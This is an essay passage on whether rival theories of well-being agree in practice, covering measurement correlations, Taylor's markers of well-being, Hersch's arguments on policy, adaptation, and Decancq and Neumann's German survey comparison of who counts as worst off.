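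Agreement between theories of well-being is therefore much weaker evidence if the true theory is not among those compared. Hybrid theories show how easily the true theory could be missing. Suppose that well-being consists in friendships that a person enjoys. A programme might give its recipients more friends and more pleasure, but the extra pleasure might come from television while they enjoyed their friends less than before. The programme would score well on both pleasure and friendship, but make people worse off according to the hybrid theory. Agreement between theories doesn't necessarily extend to combinations of them. People may also leave a theory out deliberately, possibly for moral reasons.

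The credences given to the theories are themselves opinions, but when V has the same probability on all four theories, it makes no difference how the council divides its confidence between them. A committed hedonist and a committed objective-list theorist who both give 0.1 to "none of these" will both get a bound of 0.81. Supporters of triangulation hope for this result, and it is a real achievement. But the bound still depends on the probability given to "none of these", and somebody who puts that at 0.5 will get a bound of only 0.45 from the same trial.

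If the findings are stronger on some theories than on others, the bound also depends on how credence is divided among the theories. Suppose V has a probability of 0.95 on hedonism and life-satisfaction theory, 0.9 on preference theory and 0.5 on objective-list theory. The council's credences give a bound of about 0.76. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in objective-list theory and 0.1 in each of the others gets a bound of 0.58. Neither can use the trial to decide which credences to have.

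Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, apply this kind of reasoning to whether any existing AI system has well-being. They focus on language agents, programs that combine a language model with a written memory and a routine for making plans. They consider hedonism, desire theory and objective-list theory in turn, and argue that these theories, combined with a wide range of theories of the mind, imply that language agents have well-being. One of their examples is an agent in a simulated town that had the goal of giving a Valentine's Day party and invited all the residents. Many philosophers define desire by how an agent is disposed to act, and on that definition the agent wanted the party. Others hold that desiring something means being disposed to take pleasure in it, in which case the agent may have wanted nothing if it isn't conscious.

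If desire theory is true, the probability that language agents have well-being depends on how confident we are in different accounts of what a desire is. If only conscious beings can have well-being, the probability may drop on all three theories, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini have to argue against that requirement separately. They argue that uncertainty about whether language agents have well-being is enough to require people to rethink how they treat these systems, but don't claim to have proved that they have it.

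### Shared questionnaires and shared temperaments

The measurement argument fails if the measures share causes unrelated to what they are supposed to detect. Hudson (2026), in *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science*, thinks this problem is serious enough to reject arguments from independent agreement altogether. Their defenders usually assume conditional independence, which means that once we know whether a claim is true, knowing the result of one procedure doesn't help us predict the result of another. Hudson replies that a scientist could then raise the support for her claim as high as possible by repeating an experiment with trivial changes. This is a better objection to assuming independence than to relying on it where it exists. Changing one word in a questionnaire leaves its biases in place, so the errors of the two versions aren't independent, and Hudson himself traces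 the problem to common causes of this sort. He also cites work on voting by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, which found that a large group can be less reliable than a single person when common causes mislead everybody.

One obvious reason measures of well-being agree is that the same person often fills in all the questionnaires. In *Measuring Well-Being* (2018), Fallon Goodman and colleagues compared two popular sets of questions. One set covered subjective well-being, which combines life satisfaction with the balance of pleasant and unpleasant emotion. The other covered PERMA, the psychologist Martin Seligman's list of five elements of flourishing: positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Among 517 adults, the correlation between the two was 0.98 after adjustment for measurement error. The two sets also had similar correlations with 24 strengths of character,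 such as curiosity and gratitude. Goodman and colleagues concluded that PERMA doesn't measure a new type of well-being.

Seligman replied in *PERMA and the Building Blocks of Well-Being* (2018) that the five elements are what subjective well-being is built from, so a high correlation is no surprise, and it can still be useful to know about each element separately. Both sides can be right. The correlation of 0.98 doesn't show whether the elements produce subjective well-being, whether the two sets of questions ask about nearly the same thing, or whether people simply answer all questions about their lives with the same general attitude. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to follow Campbell and Fiske's advice and measure an element such as relationships or accomplishment without asking the person concerned. Until then, a council that used both sets of questions shouldn't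 treat the results as independent evidence.

Temperament is another common cause. Jeromy Anglim and colleagues, in *Predicting Psychological and Subjective Well-Being From Personality* (2020), combined 462 samples totalling 334,567 people to study subjective well-being and psychological well-being, which includes purpose, autonomy and good relationships with others. Neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood), extraversion and conscientiousness were the strongest correlates of well-being, and they were related to both kinds. Calm, sociable people therefore tend to score well on both, which partly explains why the two correlate.

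A correlation between personality and well-being doesn't show that the well-being scores are biased. Anxious people may really have less pleasant lives and more difficult relationships, in which case temperament affects well-being itself. Temperament may also affect how people use a scale from 0 to 10. The correlation can't separate these possibilities, particularly since people usually describe their own personalities on a questionnaire too. But the personality findings do show that measures of quite different constructs can rise and fall together without each detecting a separate fact about how a person's life is going.

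Temperament is less of a problem in a randomised trial than in a survey. Random assignment will put roughly equal numbers of anxious people in each group, so on average temperament won't create a false effect. But random assignment doesn't prevent bias from gratitude. Recipients know whether they have had therapy, and if they want to please the people who provided it, they may give more positive answers about their moods, satisfaction and preferences alike.

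An invented example shows how differently this affects the two arguments. Suppose there is a 30% chance that recipients answer so generously that a favourable finding is no better than a coin toss, and that the questionnaires are then all right or all wrong together. Otherwise, each finding has a 90% chance of being correct, independently of the others. Each questionnaire is then right 78% of the time (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5) and wrong 22% of the time. If three such questionnaires measured a single target and their errors were always independent, all three would be wrong about 1% of the time. The shared bias raises this to about 15%, so anyone relying on the measurement argument would greatly underestimate the chance that all three are wrong.

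For the theory-by-theory argument, the council lowers the probability of V from 0.9 to 0.78 on hedonism, life-satisfaction theory and preference theory. It can keep 0.9 for the objective list if that result comes from medical records. The bound then falls from 0.81 to about 0.73. The shared bias weakens the argument only by making each finding less trustworthy, and the council can allow for that one measure at a time.

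### How often measures agree by chance

Suppose a research group tests a hundred programmes, and all four measures agree on the direction of the effect for 40 of them. Whether that is impressive depends on how strongly the effects on different measures are correlated. Four independent coin tosses would all match for only 12 or 13 of the programmes, but that is the wrong comparison because the effects are not independent.

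Take two measures, and suppose that across many programmes their effects are jointly normal with a mean of zero. In other words, the effects follow bell curves centred on no effect, and so does any weighted sum of them. If the correlation between the effects is ρ, the probability that both have the same sign is

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

with the arcsine in radians. When ρ is 0 this is one half. When ρ is 0.5 the arcsine is π/6, so the probability is 1/2 + 1/6, or two thirds. With more measures, the gap between independent and correlated effects grows quickly:

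| Number of measures | Chance that all share a sign, if independent | If every pair correlates at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 2/5 |
| 8 | 1/128 | 2/9 |

The case of four measures explains the last column. If we draw five independent numbers from the same bell curve and subtract the first from each of the other four, the four differences correlate at 0.5, because the first number contributes half the variance of each. All four differences are positive only if the first number is the smallest of the five, and all four are negative only if it is the largest. Each of these has a probability of 1/5, so the differences all have the same sign with a probability of 2/5. With a correlation of 0.5, we should therefore expect the four measures to agree in sign on 40 programmes out of a hundred, even if no programme has any tendency to do good.

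The same arithmetic applies to the errors in a single trial. Suppose a programme has no effect. By luck, the people assigned to it may be slightly more cheerful than the comparison group, which raises their scores on every measure that depends on cheerfulness. When two measures correlate across people, their chance errors in the trial correlate to the same degree. A useless programme will therefore appear to help on all four measures in one trial out of sixteen if the measures are independent, but in one out of five if every pair correlates at 0.5. If two measures correlate at 0.98, the apparent effects will have the same sign about 94% of the time. Researchers can reduce these shared errors by measuring everyone before the programme starts and adjusting for their initial scores, which removes much of the influence of lasting temperament.

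A mean of zero is also a generous assumption, because people rarely run trials of programmes that they expect to fail. If 90% of programmes have a positive effect on each measure, four measures will agree on about 66% of programmes (0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴) even if they are otherwise unrelated. To claim that agreement is unusually common, a researcher has to find more of it than the correlations between measures and the average effect would together produce. The theory-by-theory argument for a particular programme doesn't require this. If job placement improves all four properties, it makes people better off on all four theories, even if the agreement was predictable.

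## Why rival theories may agree in practice

Theories of well-being disagree about what well-being consists in, but they have more in common on what causes it and what shows that someone has it. A council choosing between programmes also needs to know these things. Several philosophers therefore expect rival theories to agree on many practical questions. If they are right, the council could predict much of the agreement between its measures before running a trial.

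### Markers of well-being

Hedonists don't think that health is part of well-being. But illness often hurts, so a hedonist who wants to know how people's lives are going still has a reason to ask about their health. Taylor (2015), in *The markers of wellbeing*, uses this kind of overlap to draw up a list of things that a government could measure without choosing a theory. He calls them markers of well-being. On his definition, X is a marker if at least one of these is true on every mainstream theory, meaning roughly every theory that is well established and widely held:

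1. X is constitutive of well-being, so it is at least part of what well-being is.
2. X reliably produces well-being in individuals.
3. X reliably indicates well-being in individuals.

Rival theories can agree that something matters to well-being without agreeing on whether it is a part, a cause or a sign of it. Many objective-list theories count health as part of well-being. For a preference theorist, health matters because people want it and because illness stops them from getting other things they want. For a hedonist, it matters because healthy people tend to be happier. Happiness is the whole of well-being for a hedonist, but for a preference theorist it is largely a sign that someone is getting what she wants.

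Taylor uses "reliably" to mean most of the time and in a variety of circumstances. For example, some studies find that religion tends to improve well-being, although some cults have made their members miserable. He specifies individuals to exclude things like a country's GDP. People in richer countries may well have better lives, but GDP affects a particular person only through other things, such as her income and access to healthcare.

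Taylor fills his list in stages:

| Stage | Criteria | Markers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A strong case on every mainstream theory, and a good fit with common sense | Happiness, health |
| 2 | The same, plus evidence of correlation with the markers from stage 1 | Life satisfaction, success in realising central goals and values, supportive personal relationships, personal development |
| 3 | The same, with more weight on correlation and less on common sense | Leisure, adequate income or resources, rewarding employment |

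He regards the list as provisional and thinks someone could make a case for adding autonomy and self-respect. He also admits that some markers suit some theories better than others. Success in realising one's goals, for example, fits awkwardly with hedonism because it can take years of unhappy struggle.

The correlation criterion makes the list poor evidence that the theories agree. Suppose an objective-list theorist thinks it is good for people to face painful truths about their own lives. If people who face such truths are on average less happy than people who don't, this good will do badly on the criterion and probably won't get onto the list. Yet hedonists and objective-list theorists disagree most about goods of this kind. The markers that remain will tend to rise and fall with happiness, partly because Taylor chose them for doing so. This doesn't undermine his aim of finding measures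 that most people will accept. But a researcher who found that the nine markers move together could not treat this as independent evidence that rival theories agree.

People can also agree that two things matter without agreeing on how much. Suppose working overtime would raise a woman's income by 0.4 standard deviations and reduce her leisure by 0.3. Let v be the value of a standard deviation of income divided by the value of a standard deviation of leisure. The overtime makes her better off if 0.4v is greater than 0.3, which means v must be above 0.75. Agreeing that income and leisure both matter implies only that v is above zero. A hedonist would estimate v from the pleasure that money and free time bring. An objective-list theorist who thinks leisure is good in itself might arrive at a lower figure and advise her to turn the overtime down.

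The council also can't just add up the markers. Income is on the list only because of what it makes possible, such as better food and therefore better health, so a total that included both income and health would count some benefits twice. Taylor accepts that his approach doesn't separate what well-being consists of from its causes and signs. He considers this a slight loss of detail, worth accepting in return for broad support. That seems right for a government that only wants to monitor how its citizens are doing, but the missing detail could determine whether a council should choose job placement or therapy.

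### Why policy might narrow the disagreement

Hersch's *The Narrowed Domain of Disagreement for Well-Being Policy* gives three reasons to expect less disagreement about public policy than about well-being in general.

Hersch begins by noting that liberal democracies leave much of private life alone, even where a policy might make people better off. Suppose a woman wants to buy her spouse a birthday present, but trying to find the perfect one makes her severely anxious. Buying it may be good for her on a preference theory and bad for her on a hedonic one. Since governments shouldn't have policies on birthday presents, they don't need to know which theory is right. Hersch accepts that some disputes will remain. If most people have no wish to spend time outdoors, national parks may look like a waste of money on a preference theory, but a good investment on an objective list that includes contact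 with nature.

This argument shows that governments will face fewer disagreements, but not that the theories will disagree about a smaller share of the questions governments face. Suppose the theories disagree about 30 of 100 questions. If half of the questions are private and the disagreements are spread evenly, the government faces 50 questions and 15 disagreements, so the rate is still 30%. The rate falls only if the theories disagree more often about private questions than about public ones, and Hersch gives no evidence that they do.

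His next reason is limited specificity. Policies apply to groups, so a disagreement about one unusual person rarely matters. Amartya Sen once described a rich man who is malnourished because he chooses to fast. He might be doing well by his own preferences and badly by a measure of his health. But nearly all malnourished people have no choice about it, so Hersch thinks that policymakers can ignore him. Measures of well-being are also more accurate for groups than for individuals. Finding a dime can noticeably raise someone's reported satisfaction with life, but in a large group such errors tend to cancel out. (They cancel only if they go in different directions. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that most of the group shares.)

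His last reason is limited practicality. Many disagreements between theories appear only in imaginary cases, such as the experience machine, which no government can offer. There are more realistic examples, like a wife who never discovers that her husband is having an affair. But to be sure that only the unknown fact harms her, we have to assume that the affair doesn't affect how he treats her or what other people think of her, and then the example is no longer very realistic. In ordinary life, things that are bad for people usually make their experiences worse too.

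Hersch concedes that the extent of the overlap depends on the details of each theory and on which policies are under consideration. It also depends on who is asking, because his first two reasons apply to governments in particular. If someone asks an AI for advice about a birthday present and her case is unusual, the AI can't ignore that on the grounds that most people are different.

Some utilitarians go further and claim that the theories overlap so much that the practical implications of utilitarianism probably don't depend on which theory is true. People mostly want things that objective-list theorists consider worthwhile, they tend to be happier when they get them, and they come to want more of what they have enjoyed. This explains well why friendship counts as good and chronic pain as bad on every theory. It is less helpful for choosing between two programmes that both do good, which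 utilitarians need to do because they think the right option is the one that does the most good.

### How the parts of a good life support one another

Bishop (2016) offers a causal explanation of why the measures might move together. He compares philosophers of well-being to people in the dark who each feel one part of an elephant and mistake it for the whole. Hedonists have found positive feelings, Aristotelians have found good character traits and preference theorists have found success in getting what one wants. According to Bishop, in a happy life good feelings, attitudes and traits help a person to succeed, and her successes strengthen them. He calls this self-maintaining cycle a positive causal network, an idea that builds on the philosopher Richard Boyd's work.

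Bishop identifies well-being with being in such a network. In The Brains Blog's *Feelin' Groovy*, he explains that a network is stronger if it could survive harsher conditions, and that a stronger network means greater well-being. A person can also have fragments of a network, so someone whose life is otherwise going badly is still better off for having one good friend. Bishop argues that this theory makes better sense of psychological research than its rivals do, and that it fits common sense reasonably well.

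Many people will find some implications of Bishop's theory hard to accept. For example, a woman's friendships, projects and career might sustain one another while she is miserable and never feels any pleasure. If she really has a positive causal network, the theory implies that she is doing well. The kind of evidence Bishop uses is also open to question. *The Good Life*, a review of his 2015 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, asks why someone who finds Aristotle's account of well-being compelling should give it up because another account better explains what psychologists study.

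Triangulation needs only the causal claim that these networks exist, which a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out is consistent with any theory of well-being. Bishop himself separates this claim from the claim about well-being. In a passage from his book quoted in Metapsychology's review, *The Good Life*, he hopes to persuade readers that positive psychologists study these networks even if the networks have nothing to do with well-being.

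If pleasure, success, relationships and health do sustain one another, then measures of them will correlate for a reason that has nothing to do with shared questionnaires or cheerful temperaments. Agreement on the direction of a programme's effect should be common too. A simplified example shows why. Suppose that each unit of improvement in mood eventually raises health by half a unit, and that each unit of improvement in health raises mood by half a unit. A programme directly raises mood by 1. This raises health by 0.5, which raises mood by another 0.25, and so on. The totals are:

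Mood: 1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 + … = 4/3

Health: 0.5 + 0.125 + 0.03125 + … = 2/3

So a programme that acts directly only on mood also improves health. Suppose another programme directly raises health by 1 and does nothing directly for mood. Its total effects are 2/3 on mood and 4/3 on health. Both programmes improve both measures, but the first is better for mood and the second is better for health. Because of the network, people who judge by mood and people who judge by health can agree that either programme beats doing nothing, but they would still disagree about which to choose.

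How much this matters depends on the strength of the links. If the direct effect of the health programme is c instead of 1, its totals become 2c/3 and 4c/3. The mood programme is then better on both measures when c is less than 0.5, the health programme is better on both when c is more than 2, and the measures disagree when c is in between. If the links were 0.9 instead of 0.5, the measures would disagree only when c was between about 0.9 and 1.1. So when two programmes have similar direct effects, the links have to be very strong for the measures to agree on which is better.

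It is unclear whether the parts of well-being strongly reinforce one another in most people's lives. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds this kind of causal unity plausible for the best and worst lives, but is less sure about the middling lives that most people seem to lead. A person might do well at work while her family life suffers from neglect. Her success at work is then making another part of her life worse, and different measures of her well-being may move in opposite directions.

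### Adaptation to hardship

People's adaptation to hardship, the usual worry about life satisfaction, is a problem for other measures too. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* quotes a 1985 remark by Sen that deprived people who have adapted can score high on happiness or desire-fulfilment. The point about limited specificity doesn't help much here, because Sen was describing whole groups, such as oppressed minorities and exploited workers. If most members of a group have adapted, the group's average will reflect it.

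Hersch replies that people who have learned to enjoy small mercies can still enjoy large ones. An exploited worker may fear radical change but still want better access to a bathroom and a less abusive boss. A woman who is grateful when her husband lets her go for an escorted walk would probably enjoy driving by herself too. Hersch accepts that adaptation can make deprived groups look better off than they are and privileged groups look worse off, but he doubts that it often changes which group looks better off.

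His examples are a good reason to expect agreement on the direction of an improvement. Wren-Lewis (2014) argues for a related view, that happiness indicates local changes in well-being. If so, an adapted person's mood might reveal little about how her life compares with other people's, but a rise in her mood could still show that something had got better. Since a trial of a programme measures such changes, adaptation may distort its results less than those of a survey of who is worst off. But people also adapt to improvements, so if the council waited a year to measure mood, it might find no effect even though the gains in health and income had lasted.

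The claim about reversals is harder to defend. Sen (2002), in *Health*, warned that people's reports of their own illnesses can be extremely misleading. In the Indian state of Kerala, people lived longest but reported far more illness than people in Bihar, where lives were much shorter. His explanation was that people with little education or medical care may not recognise that they are ill. *Morbidity transition at the national and sub-national level and their determinants* found that Kerala had the highest rate of reported illness in India in every survey it examined from 1995 to 2018. In 2018 the rate was 294 per thousand people in Kerala, against 79 nationally.

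Some of this difference may be real, because a population that lives longer has more old people with chronic diseases. Chen and Mahal (2010), in *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly*, tested more directly for differences in perception. They used a 1995–96 survey that included older people's ratings of their own health and objective indicators of disability and illness, and found that region generally had a significant effect on how women perceived their health. This evidence shows that a self-report and an objective indicator can rank whole populations in opposite orders. It doesn't refute Hersch, because reporting an illness is different from being unhappy.

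What the council should do about adaptation depends on what has gone wrong. *Which problem of adaptation* distinguishes two arguments. The first is that adaptation is a counterexample to theories on which well-being is a mental state, because the deprived person really is happy but her life is still bad for her. The second is that nobody can measure happiness or satisfaction well once people have adapted. A better questionnaire might solve the measurement problem, but it would not help if the deprived person really is happy, as Ruth is. Both problems may occur, since *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* argues that adaptation is a range of processes. In earlier work, Taylor recommends using subjective and objective measures together, though he doesn't consider this a complete solution. Using both would at least show the council that the two conflicted.

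### Changing experience and desire directly

Hersch can set the experience machine aside because no policymaker has one, but an AI that could alter people's experiences or desires directly might make such cases relevant to policy. Measures of well-being tend to agree in large part because most programmes improve people's feelings by improving their lives. A direct intervention could raise one measure without changing the others. Taylor points out that if people who smile a lot tend to have high well-being, a government could learn something by counting smiles, but it would be foolish to hand out drugs that made people smile involuntarily. A preference theorist can see happiness in the same way. It is usually a sign that people are getting what they want, but it might not be if an AI produced it directly.

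Utilitarians who think that the theories overlap in practice also recognise that technology could change this. If people could engineer their descendants to be blissful and completely passive, it would matter a great deal which theory was true. People already disagree about a milder case, the use of drugs to improve the moods of people who aren't ill. In a chapter of *Well-Being in Contemporary Society* (Søraker, van der Rijt and colleagues, 2015), Birgit Beck and Barbara Stroop argue that these drugs can improve genuine well-being, contrary to the common view that they produce only a fake kind of happiness.

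The unanimity rule gives some protection. If an AI offered people a life of passive bliss, their moods would improve enormously, but they would lose friendships, knowledge and achievements. The objective-list measure would therefore fall, and the rule would not count the change as an improvement. The protection is weaker if the AI can also change people's desires. People who would have refused the offer might afterwards want nothing else and judge that their lives were going very well. Researchers who studied them then would find gains in pleasure and life satisfaction, and only the objective-list measure would clearly fall. The preference result would depend on whether the researchers used the desires people had before the intervention or the ones it gave them.

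## How often measures agree on who is badly off

Which people count as worst off can depend on the measure of well-being used. To find out how often it does, Decancq and Neumann scored 14,027 people on five measures and compared who ranked lowest on each. The people were all aged 25 or over and had answered the relevant questions in 2010 in the German Socio-Economic Panel, a large yearly household survey.

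### Five measures of the same people

The five measures were:

1. Income: the household's monthly income after taxes and benefits, with an adjustment for the number of people living on it.
2. A composite index: a single score for income, health and unemployment, with the same weights for everyone (a statistical procedure supplied the weights).
3. Life satisfaction, from 0 to 10.
4. Equivalent income: income adjusted for how much a person minds any illness or unemployment.
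5. Risk-adjusted utility: a measure that starts from the same preferences as equivalent income but also takes account of how people feel about risk.

The five measures only partly match the four constructs that triangulation requires. The composite index is a short objective list, and equivalent income and risk-adjusted utility are both preference measures. Income does not count as well-being under any of the four theories, and none of the measures is hedonic.

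The composite index and equivalent income cover the same three things but can rank people differently. Suppose Anna earns 2,000 euros a month and would give up 1,200 to cure her migraines. Ben earns 1,500 euros, has slightly worse health, and would give up only 300 for a cure. A composite index of income and health will rank Anna above Ben because she has more of both. But her equivalent income is 800 euros and his is 1,200, so she ranks below him on that measure.

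Risk-adjusted utility scores everyone's life from 0, for the worst possible combination of income, health and employment, to 1, for the best. The score depends on how likely the best life would have to be before someone would give up her present life for a gamble between those two extremes. A person who dislikes risk would need very good odds, so her life gets a higher score than that of someone in the same circumstances who doesn't mind risk. The survey had no questions about such gambles, so Decancq and Neumann used people's general willingness to take risks to split the sample into a cautious half and a bolder half.

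Decancq and Neumann counted the bottom 9.2% on each measure as the worst off, because 9.2% of people had rated their satisfaction at 4 or below. The table uses their figures to compare these groups with the whole sample.

| | Everyone | Worst off on income | On the composite index | On life satisfaction | On equivalent income | On risk-adjusted utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income (euros) | 1,705 | 619 | 980 | 1,317 | 1,125 | 1,166 |
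| Health (0 to 100) | 76 | 71 | 59 | 58 | 37 | 37 |
| Life satisfaction (0 to 10) | 7.0 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| Unemployed | 6% | 33% | 70% | 17% | 24% | 22% |
| Disabled | 16% | 18% | 32% | 30% | 59% | 57% |
| Pensioners | 33% | 32% | 24% | 34% | 56% | 59% |
| Low education | 18% | 37% | 30% | 24% | 29% | 29% |

People who are worst off on income are often unemployed, and 12% of them are single parents, compared with 5% of the sample. The worst off on the composite index are mostly unemployed, while the worst off on equivalent income are mostly disabled, and many have retired. The least satisfied people have about three quarters of the average income, but they stand out more for reporting less control over their lives and a less positive attitude towards themselves than any of the other groups.

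A government could defend targeting any of these groups. But a policy for unemployed people of working age would be very different from one for pensioners in poor health.

### Two ways to read the overlap

About 24% of the sample are among the worst off on at least one measure, but only 0.87% are among the worst off on all five. If the government helped only people who are among the worst off on all five, it would leave out more than nine in ten of the worst off on each measure, including life satisfaction.

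Yet 0.87% is far more than chance would produce. If the five measures were unrelated, the share of people at the bottom of all of them would be 0.092 to the fifth power, or about 0.0007%, which is less than one person in a sample of this size. The actual share is about 120 people, roughly 1,300 times what chance would predict.

That multiple is less impressive than it sounds, because it grows with each measure added. With only income and life satisfaction, 2.04% of people are among the worst off on both. If the two measures were unrelated, the figure would be 0.85%, so the overlap is only about 2.4 times what chance would produce.

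The 24% figure is roughly halfway between the 9.2% expected if the measures all picked out the same people and the about 38% expected if they were unrelated.

Decancq and Neumann also used rank correlations to compare how the measures order the whole sample. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put everyone in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Income and life satisfaction have a rank correlation of only 0.25. If scores on both follow bell curves, the two measures put the same person ahead in about 58% of randomly chosen pairs, compared with 50% if they were unrelated.

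Income and the composite index correlate at 0.51, partly because income is one of the index's components. The composite index correlates at more than 0.9 with both equivalent income and risk-adjusted utility, but even these measures often disagree about who is at the bottom. Only about 5% of the sample are among the worst off on both the composite index and equivalent income, which is little more than half of each measure's worst-off group. The disagreement is about unemployed people, who nearly all rank at the bottom of the composite index but are spread across the lower half of the equivalent-income ranking. A high correlation across a whole population can therefore hide considerable disagreement about the people a policy is meant to help.

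### Agreement that comes from the method

Decancq and Neumann had to estimate people's preferences from life-satisfaction scores. They calculated how satisfaction varies with income, health and unemployment among people similar in age, education, personality and some other respects. If an illness lowers satisfaction as much as losing 500 euros a month, the method treats the two as equally bad.

The method lets the importance of income vary with a person's sex, age group and whether she lives with a partner, but otherwise gives everyone the same preferences. Decancq and Neumann would have liked finer groups, but they argue that individual preferences may be too idiosyncratic to use without some averaging. This may be sensible for policy, but a measure meant to respect each person's own priorities then uses the average priorities of her group.

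The correlations above 0.9 are weak evidence that objective-list theory and preference theory agree. The composite index and the two preference measures all combine the same records of income, health and unemployment, and the preference measures use similar weights for most people. The correlations might be much lower with real data on individual preferences, or with friendship and knowledge on the objective list.

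The low agreement between life satisfaction and the preference measures derived from it is more surprising. It arises because income, health, unemployment and the control variables together explain only a small part of the differences in people's satisfaction. The method also deliberately removes the effects of personality and expectations, which Decancq and Neumann regard as influences on how people use the satisfaction scale. Someone who thinks a cheerful temperament is part of a good life would say this also removes some well-being.

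The estimated values are also hard to take literally. Among the worst off on equivalent income, the average willingness to pay for perfect health is 5,764 euros a month, which is about five times their average income and more than they could actually pay. The figure does show how heavily the model weights poor health, which is why this group contains so many disabled people.

Other features of the study could make the overlap too low. Life satisfaction comes from a single question, and someone who answers 5 on a good day and 4 on a bad one will move in and out of the worst-off group, which reduces its overlap with the others. The study can't show how much of the disagreement comes from noise and how much from real differences between the constructs.

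The composite index, life satisfaction and equivalent income are the set of measures closest to triangulation. At most about 2.5% of the sample are among the worst off on all three, which is just over a quarter of the worst-off group on each measure. Adding a good hedonic measure could lower this overlap but not raise it.

The survey asked how often people had felt happy and how often they had felt sad in the past four weeks. Decancq and Neumann subtracted one answer from the other to get a crude score for feelings, which had a rank correlation of 0.50 with life satisfaction. People may give their feelings a lot of weight when they judge their lives, or they may not distinguish clearly between the two kinds of question.

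### Results from other countries

Results from Russia are similar. Fleurbaey, Schokkaert and Decancq (2009), in *What good is happiness?*, used a survey that followed Russian households from 1995 to 2003. They argue that satisfaction scores can conflict with people's own judgements about their lives, and propose equivalent income instead. A later version, *Happiness, Equivalent Incomes and Respect for Individual Preferences*, found that which groups are worst off depends on the measure used.

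In an early analysis of one year of the Russian survey, covering 7,845 people, household spending and life satisfaction had a rank correlation of 0.23, close to the German figure for income. People in the bottom tenth on equivalent income were about twice as likely as the whole sample to give the lowest of five satisfaction ratings (47% compared with 22%), but just over half of them gave a higher rating.

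According to *Does going beyond income make a difference?*, a study with Colombian data reached similar conclusions. These studies are less independent than the list of countries suggests, because the same small group of economists did most of them, and the German and Russian studies both estimated preferences from satisfaction scores.

A Belgian survey avoids that problem by asking people about their preferences directly. The MEqIn Consortium's *Measuring Equivalent Incomes* describes how interviewers questioned 3,404 adults in 2016 about their health, housing, work, use of time and consumption, and about how they would trade some of these against others. In a book on the results, Capéau and Cherchye report that the worst off may include people who neither have low incomes nor feel unhappy. So the mismatch probably doesn't come only from estimating preferences indirectly.

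Research on poverty in Peru and India, which Decancq and Neumann cite, compared low income with failure to meet basic objective standards, such as being able to read. In India, 62% of adults below the national poverty line were illiterate, but so were 52% of all adults. In Peru the figures were 27% and 20%. Moving the poverty line wouldn't have made the two measures agree much better, because a third of the richest tenth of Indians were illiterate.

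People's own views of their situation didn't closely match their incomes either. In the rural part of the Peruvian study, 42% of people below the poverty line did not consider themselves poor, and 29% of people who considered themselves poor were above the line. These findings concern poverty, so they don't directly compare theories of well-being, but they show that the weak overlap isn't limited to rich countries.

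### Groups and countries

If Hersch is right about limited specificity, measures should agree more about which groups are doing badly than about which individuals are. Decancq and Neumann don't test this, but their figures allow a rough check.

East Germans make up 21% of the sample but between 27% and 31% of the worst off, depending on the measure. It follows that 12% to 14% of East Germans are among the worst off on any given measure, compared with about 8% of West Germans. All five measures therefore agree that East Germans are more likely to be badly off, even though they agree on fewer than 1% of individuals. The same is true of divorced people and people with little education. The method doesn't guarantee this agreement, because region, divorce and education are not components of any of the measures. (Unemployed and disabled people are also more likely to be among the worst off on all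 five, but unemployment is a component of three of the measures, and disability counts towards their health scores.)

The crude score for feelings also fits this pattern. On a scale from −4 to 4, the sample average is about 0.95. The average is 0.22 among the people worst off by income, −0.10 by the composite index, −0.52 by equivalent income, −0.36 by risk-adjusted utility and −1.14 by life satisfaction. All five groups feel worse on average than the full sample, although many people are in some of the groups and not others.

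Averaging explains much of this. Suppose two measures each add together a regional component, which is the same for everyone in the region and for both measures, and a personal component, which is unrelated across the two. If the regional component has a variance of 0.1 and each personal component a variance of 0.9, the correlation between individuals' scores is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.1

Now take the average score of 100 people from each region. The personal differences mostly cancel, and their variance falls to 0.009. The correlation between regional averages is

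0.1 / (0.1 + 0.009) ≈ 0.92

Measures that hardly agree about which individuals are badly off can agree closely about which regions are, but only if the same regional differences appear in each measure. When a group does badly on one measure and well on another for a reason common to its members, a larger sample only makes the disagreement clearer.

The measures disagree about whether German pensioners are more likely than other people to be badly off. On the composite index, about 7% of pensioners are among the worst off, compared with 10% of other people. On equivalent income, the figures are 16% and 6%. Pensioners often have poor health, which counts heavily in equivalent income, but they can't be unemployed, and unemployment counts heavily in the composite index. Pensioners make up a third of the sample, so policymakers couldn't dismiss this disagreement as an unusual case.

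Agreement about a group is also less useful for deciding whom to help. If a government gave money to all East Germans because the five measures agree about them, at least 86% of the recipients would not be among the worst off on whichever measure the government preferred.

Rankings of countries agree only moderately. Using data mostly from the 1980s and 1990s, researchers found a rank correlation of about 0.5 between the share of people living on less than a dollar a day and an index of early death, illiteracy and unsafe water. This is higher than the rank correlation of 0.12 between spending and self-rated health in the Russian survey, as we would expect if Hersch's argument is right, but the measures differ too much for a firm comparison. Some pairs of countries also clearly switched order. For example, 18.8% of people in China lived on less than a dollar a day, compared with 3.1% in Egypt,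 but China did much better on the index.

Measures can also disagree about whether a whole population is making progress. Decancq and Schokkaert applied equivalent income to European survey data from 2008 and 2010, and found that the growth of well-being looked very different once they included more than income and gave extra weight to the worst off. Because they made both changes, the difference doesn't come from the choice of measure alone. In Uganda, poor people's own assessments of how poverty had changed have disagreed with income figures about whether it was rising or falling.

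## How often measures agree on what improves lives

Ruth's mood and life satisfaction give different pictures of how well she is doing, but good treatment for her heart disease would probably raise both. Similarly, measures that identify different people as worst off may still agree on what would improve people's lives, which is what the council needs to know.

The most direct evidence comes from studies that measure at least two constructs in the same people. Nearly all compare feelings with life satisfaction. Few measure preferences or objective goods, so evidence on all four constructs at once is rare.

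### Sixteen circumstances and four outcomes

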